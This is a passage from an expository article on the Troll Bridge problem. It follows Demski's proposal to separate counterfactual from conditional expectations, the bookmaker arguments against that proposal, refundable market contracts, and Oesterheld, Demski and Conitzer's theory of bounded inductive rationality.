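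Appel calls his solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one to use no exploration. Demski still considers looseness worth pursuing, especially if someone finds a better reason for it, but his stricter goal is an agent that crosses while fully respecting proofs.

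## Valuing actions by something other than conditional probability

If an agent's beliefs must respect every proof, we can only change how it decides. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the agent keep two values for each action. The first is the conditional expectation, which the agent computes from its probabilities as before. The second is the counterfactual expectation, its estimate of what the action would bring, and the agent uses only this value to choose an action.

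### The line that breaks

Line 3 of the proof for the agent with probabilities no longer holds if the agent values actions by something other than conditional probability. In that proof, if PA proves X, the claim that crossing gives −10, then the conditional expectation for crossing is −10, so the agent can cross only because of the chicken rule.

This inference fails for an agent that compares counterfactual expectations. Under the supposition, its conditional expectation for crossing is still −10, but its counterfactual expectation may be +10. It can then cross because it judges crossing to be good, and the bridge holds. So PA can't prove that □X implies X, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

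Since the proof fails, the conditional expectation need not fall to −10. Demski's example is an agent whose two expectations are both +10 for crossing and both 0 for staying. The two kinds of expectation would differ only if PA proved X, which it doesn't.

The same thing can happen with the original troll. An agent that gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99 whether or not it crosses has a counterfactual expectation of 9.8 for crossing, so it crosses. If PA can verify this from the agent's code, the agent gives crossing a probability of 1. Conditioning on crossing then changes nothing, so the conditional expectation is also 9.8.

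### Almost any counterfactuals allowed

Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for deciding by counterfactuals. Demski long resisted it because he didn't see how anyone could say which counterfactuals about mathematics are correct. He came to think that this was the wrong first question. The inventors of probability theory would have made no progress if they had started by looking for the correct probability of every event. They treated probabilities as subjective and looked for rules that any rational set of them must obey. One can treat counterfactuals the same way.

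The most permissive theory of this kind has little more than one rule. Write cf(A | B) for "if the agent did B, A would happen". Then

cf(A | B) and B together imply A.

An agent can therefore refute a counterfactual about an action only by taking that action. The permissive theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. An agent that explored at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if it had one. The permissive theory's agent tries an unpromising action only when it expects to learn enough to make up for the loss.

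This makes crossing rational, but it also makes refusing rational. An agent that starts with a counterfactual expectation of −10 for crossing can stay off the bridge forever without breaking the rule. In the comments, a reader complained that giving the agent a belief in safe crossings just writes the answer into its starting beliefs and skips everything confusing about the problem. Demski partly agreed. He said that he was only broadening the definition of a rational agent to permit crossing, and that he had no rule under which the Löbian reasoning would be irrational.

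### A losing set of bets

Demski rejects the permissive theory because he thinks a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose two expectations for an action differ. Eisenstat eventually agreed with him.

Suppose an agent gives crossing a probability of 0.1. Its conditional expectation for crossing is 8, so it gives a safe crossing a probability of 0.9 conditional on crossing. But its counterfactual expectation is −2, as if the chance of a safe crossing were only 0.4. The bookmaker offers a contract that pays the agent its payoff U plus 2 if it crosses and is void if it stays. Under the contract, the agent gains 12 after a safe crossing and loses 8 after an explosion.

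1. Before the decision, the agent values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. If it crosses, the contract is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10 on average. It crosses with probability 0.1, so the contract is worth 1. The agent gladly pays 0.2 for it.
2. At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.1. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it crossed, the contract would be worth 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 8 = 0, and if it stayed, the contract would be void. Selling is better by 0.1 in both cases.

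The agent has lost 0.1 whatever it does. The bookmaker needed only the agent's own numbers, and the agent learned nothing between the two offers that could justify changing its mind. If the counterfactual expectation were the higher of the two, the bookmaker would sell the opposite contract.

The argument assumes that the agent bets according to its conditional probabilities before the decision and values the same bet by counterfactuals while deciding. It also assumes that holding the contract doesn't affect what the agent does or what it thinks its actions would lead to. Dividing all the stakes by a thousand can make the second assumption more plausible.

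The most important assumption is that the agent gives crossing a probability above 0. An agent certain that it will stay would pay nothing for the contract. Demski replies that realistic agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that a logical inductor usually can't tell in advance which of its own expectations will be highest. He also treats a decision theory as advice that should be good for any agent, including one that is unsure what it will do.

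But the source of the uncertainty matters. Suppose the agent crosses on 10% of rounds only because exploration forces it to, and the sale goes through only when it acts deliberately. It then still holds the contract on exactly the rounds when it is valuable. The agent pays 0.2, collects an average of 1 from crossings and gets 0.09 from sales, so it gains 0.89 per round. Demski answers that the theory still *recommends* selling whichever action the agent takes, so an agent that managed to follow this advice on every round would lose.

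Demski's earlier essay *Dutch-Booking CDT* points out that the possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. (CDT is causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would cause.) If the agent gave crossing a probability of 0.001, the contract would be worth only 0.01. Logical induction forbids only unlimited losses, so by its standards an agent could perhaps keep a large disagreement about an action it hardly ever takes, such as crossing, if it habitually refuses to cross.

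A related argument needs only one offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes holds money only a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 25 cents. But at least one box must contain $3, so the buyer must give some box at least an even chance of holding money. With the contents held fixed, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so causal decision theory recommends buying it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the case to a series of bets on which the buyer is certain to lose money.

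### Counterfactuals that experience never corrects

Demski doubts that an agent with bad counterfactuals would learn better ones from its payoffs. His example is a repeated form of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent may take either a big box alone or both the big box and a small one. The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the big box, and nothing otherwise.

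Suppose a market has a separate counterfactual price for each action and gives the agent a 50% chance of taking only the big box. The dominant traders think the choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, so they price "big box only" at $5 and "both" at $6. A dissenting trader expects $10 from "big box only" and $1 from "both", and would be right about whichever choice the agent made. This trader buys a share in "big box only" at $5 and sells a share in "both" at $6.

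If the agent takes only the big box and gets $10, the first share is worth $10, and the dissenter gains $5 on it. But the dominant traders have learned that the big box was full, so they raise the price of "both" to $11, and the dissenter loses $5 on that trade. If the agent takes both boxes and gets $1, the prices fall to $0 and $1, so the dissenter loses $5 on the first trade and gains $5 on the second. The dissenter therefore never makes any money, even though it describes every observed payoff correctly.

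Eisenstat at one point defended the market's behaviour. The agent might believe that the predictor fills the big box only when the agent takes it as an experiment, and no experiment could refute that belief. Demski thinks this defence gives up too much, since an agent should be able to learn which of two banknotes is worth more by taking each of them. A reader doubted the example itself, because the price of the option not taken might stay the same instead of following the dominant traders, and the dissenter would then profit. Demski said that he had tried and failed to find a winning strategy for the dissenter, but had no proof that none exists.

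### Agreement in practice, freedom inside the proof

Demski's preferred theory is a restricted version of the permissive one. It has two requirements:

- As the agent learns, its counterfactual and conditional expectations must approach each other, at least where it gets good feedback.
- A proof that an action implies an outcome must not by itself fix the counterfactual expectation of that action.

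The first is meant to protect the agent from the bookmaker. The second means that line 3 of the proof still fails, because the two expectations can differ under the supposition that PA proves X, a situation that never arises.

Demski expects agreement in practice because a disagreement is itself worth investigating. Suppose an agent that refuses to cross gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that crossing always brings +10, and otherwise expects −10. It loses 9.8 on average by making a trial crossing. But a 1% chance of gaining 10 on every later round is worth 0.1 a round, so the trial is worthwhile if the agent cares equally about all rounds and more than 98 remain after the trial. This works only if the agent is patient and doesn't fear that a single trial could be catastrophic, and if the troll doesn't count such trials as exploration.

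A set of rules for counterfactuals that meets both requirements is missing. Stipulating that the two expectations are equal would not work, because the counterfactual expectation would then fall with the conditional one as soon as PA proved X, and the proof against crossing would succeed again.

### Contracts with a refund

The most concrete suggestion is to use conditional contracts to set counterfactual expectations. A trader buys a contract on what happens if the agent crosses, and gets the money back if the agent stays. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the dissenting trader's bet on the option not taken would be void, so that trader would make $5 every time and the dominant traders would run out of money.

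A trader can already build such contracts from ordinary shares, as Appel's enforcer does. But the share in "the agent crosses and U = 10" becomes worthless once PA proves X, and the price of the whole contract falls to 0 with it. An agent that acts on these prices therefore faces the Troll Bridge problem again.

So Demski wants contracts that traders can't take apart. Suppose such a contract costs $0.90 when a proof of X appears. A trader who sells it earns nothing if the agent stays, because the buyer gets a refund. If the agent crosses because the contract is at $0.90, the bridge holds and the seller loses 10 cents. Traders therefore learn no reason from experience to push the price down, and the agent would cross. The agent would still need a chicken rule, since contracts on an action it never takes would always be void. But it would no longer follow that the chicken rule was the only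 possible reason for crossing.

The difficulty is that traders can still buy and sell ordinary shares alongside the new contract. Suppose the market gives crossing a probability of 0.2. After a proof of X, a share in "the agent crosses and U = 10" costs nothing. A trader sells one contract for $0.90, takes one of these free shares, and sells nine-tenths of a share in "the agent crosses" for $0.18.

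| What happens | Contract | Free share | Sale of "crosses" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | −0.10 | +1.00 | −0.72 | +0.18 |
| Explosion | +0.90 | 0 | −0.72 | +0.18 |
| Agent stays | 0 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The trader makes 18 cents in every case. A guaranteed profit of this kind is the traditional argument for the rule that the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, and Demski acknowledges that his proposal radically rejects that rule. He can say that the loss is harmless, because it would occur only after a proof that, if all goes well, never appears. But the market has to be built so that no trader would claim this money if the proof did appear, and nobody has shown how to build such a market while keeping the other guarantees of logical induction.

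In the essay, Demski recalls that someone may once have worked out refundable contracts for logical induction. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct them, and he suspects the contracts responded to proofs anyway. When he sketched the inseparable version in the comments, he admitted that it "sounds like a huge hack".

### A troll that punishes the difference

If the repair depends on a possible difference between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing, the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while the two differ. Suppose PA proves X. Then the conditional expectation is −10. If the agent crosses anyway, its counterfactual expectation must have been higher, so the troll blows up the bridge. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

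Demski accepts the derivation but doesn't think it is important. This troll punishes everyone who decides differently from an agent that uses conditional expectations, and that agent doesn't cross. Nobody can cross safely, so refusing is sensible, and the problem fails his second test, which requires that the agent have a way out. In his view, an agent that crosses because crossing looks good by *some* reasonable expectation has crossed for a good reason, and a troll who doesn't accept that reason as good has made the problem impossible.

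His reply holds for agents that fully respect proofs. An agent in Appel's capped market acts on its conditional expectations, so the troll has no disagreement to punish. If Appel's argument is right, the agent would cross and collect the 10.

A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposed a subtler troll. An agent has to work out its counterfactuals somehow, say in a system Z separate from PA. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Z is inconsistent. If Z has the same powers of inference as PA, one can repeat the Löbian proof inside Z, and the agent refuses to cross. The reader added that if some Z lacked the feature that causes this problem, the agent could use Z for all its reasoning and would not need a second system.

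Demski answers that Z can be extremely weak. Since a counterfactual may contradict what PA proves, it needn't obey much logic, and a weak enough Z can't carry out the proof. This blocks the reader's argument but makes the first requirement harder to meet, because a weaker Z does less to make the counterfactuals match what happens.

### Inductors without logic

One could go further and remove logic from the inductor, so that its market trades only on future observations and receives no list of theorems. An agent using this inductor would have no proof of X to respect and could learn from its payoffs that crossing is safe.

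Demski agrees that Troll Bridge doesn't seem to arise for such an agent at first. He worries that a good learner may come to trust a system much like PA, because traders who reason in that system predict many things well. If they gain enough influence over the prices, their proof that crossing is bad can stop the agent, just as a theorem from the deductive process would. He concedes that his own proposal has a similar weakness, since an unlucky initial distribution of wealth among the traders could make it vulnerable to the proof.

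He is more optimistic about learners in general than this suggests. He finds it plausible that reinforcement learners would end up crossing because they discard any hypothesis that does badly at the bridge, and that the same is true of agents based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis may describe the environment only partially. But their crossing wouldn't show which step of the agent's reasoning had been wrong, which is what he wants a theory of counterfactuals to explain.

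### An agent judged only by what it receives

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach, which leaves the payoffs of untaken actions undefined. On each round their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward, a number from 0 to 1. It consults a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

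- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. Over the tests, the total reward minus the total promised must fall without limit on the rounds when the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction that resembles the market of a logical inductor. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and collects the actual reward. To give every hypothesis further chances, the auction also pays the i-th one an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) on round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total allowance paid out per round shrinks to 0, so the agent can't keep overestimating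 its rewards.

They prove that a program can run this auction with only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses need. They also prove that if some easily identified option always brings at least a certain computable reward when the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take only the big box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though this isn't guaranteed.

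The guarantee applies to the original Troll Bridge if we use Appel's rescaled payoffs, in which a safe crossing brings 1 and staying brings 0.5. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends crossing and promises 1. If PA is consistent, crossing brings 1 on every test, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. From then on the agent's estimate is 1, and since it mustn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1. The agent therefore crosses on nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends staying because of some proof can accurately promise only 0.5, so it loses to the hypothesis that promises 1 for crossing.

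This agent crosses because it gives proofs no special weight when choosing, so it doesn't reach Demski's goal of crossing while respecting proofs. Its safety also depends on how good its tests are. Against the troll that also punishes crossing without a good record, every test would fail and the agent would learn to stay, as the reward-averaging learner does.

Oesterheld and colleagues considered the more obvious design, in which the agent maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. They say it fails because of the problem with untaken actions that Garrabrant described in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Random choices would solve the problem, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise. They conjecture that one could build agents that meet their criterion by using logical inductors with pseudorandom choices, and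 leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make the agent's beliefs coherent.

Demski's restricted theory remains a proposal. One reader has since announced a theory of logical counterfactuals that is supposed to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid exploitation by the bookmaker, but said that it was not yet fully formal and had no account of learning. Demski and colleagues' 2025 results on agents that keep their decision rule bear on another of his open questions about these theories, but they don't provide the contracts that his repair needs.
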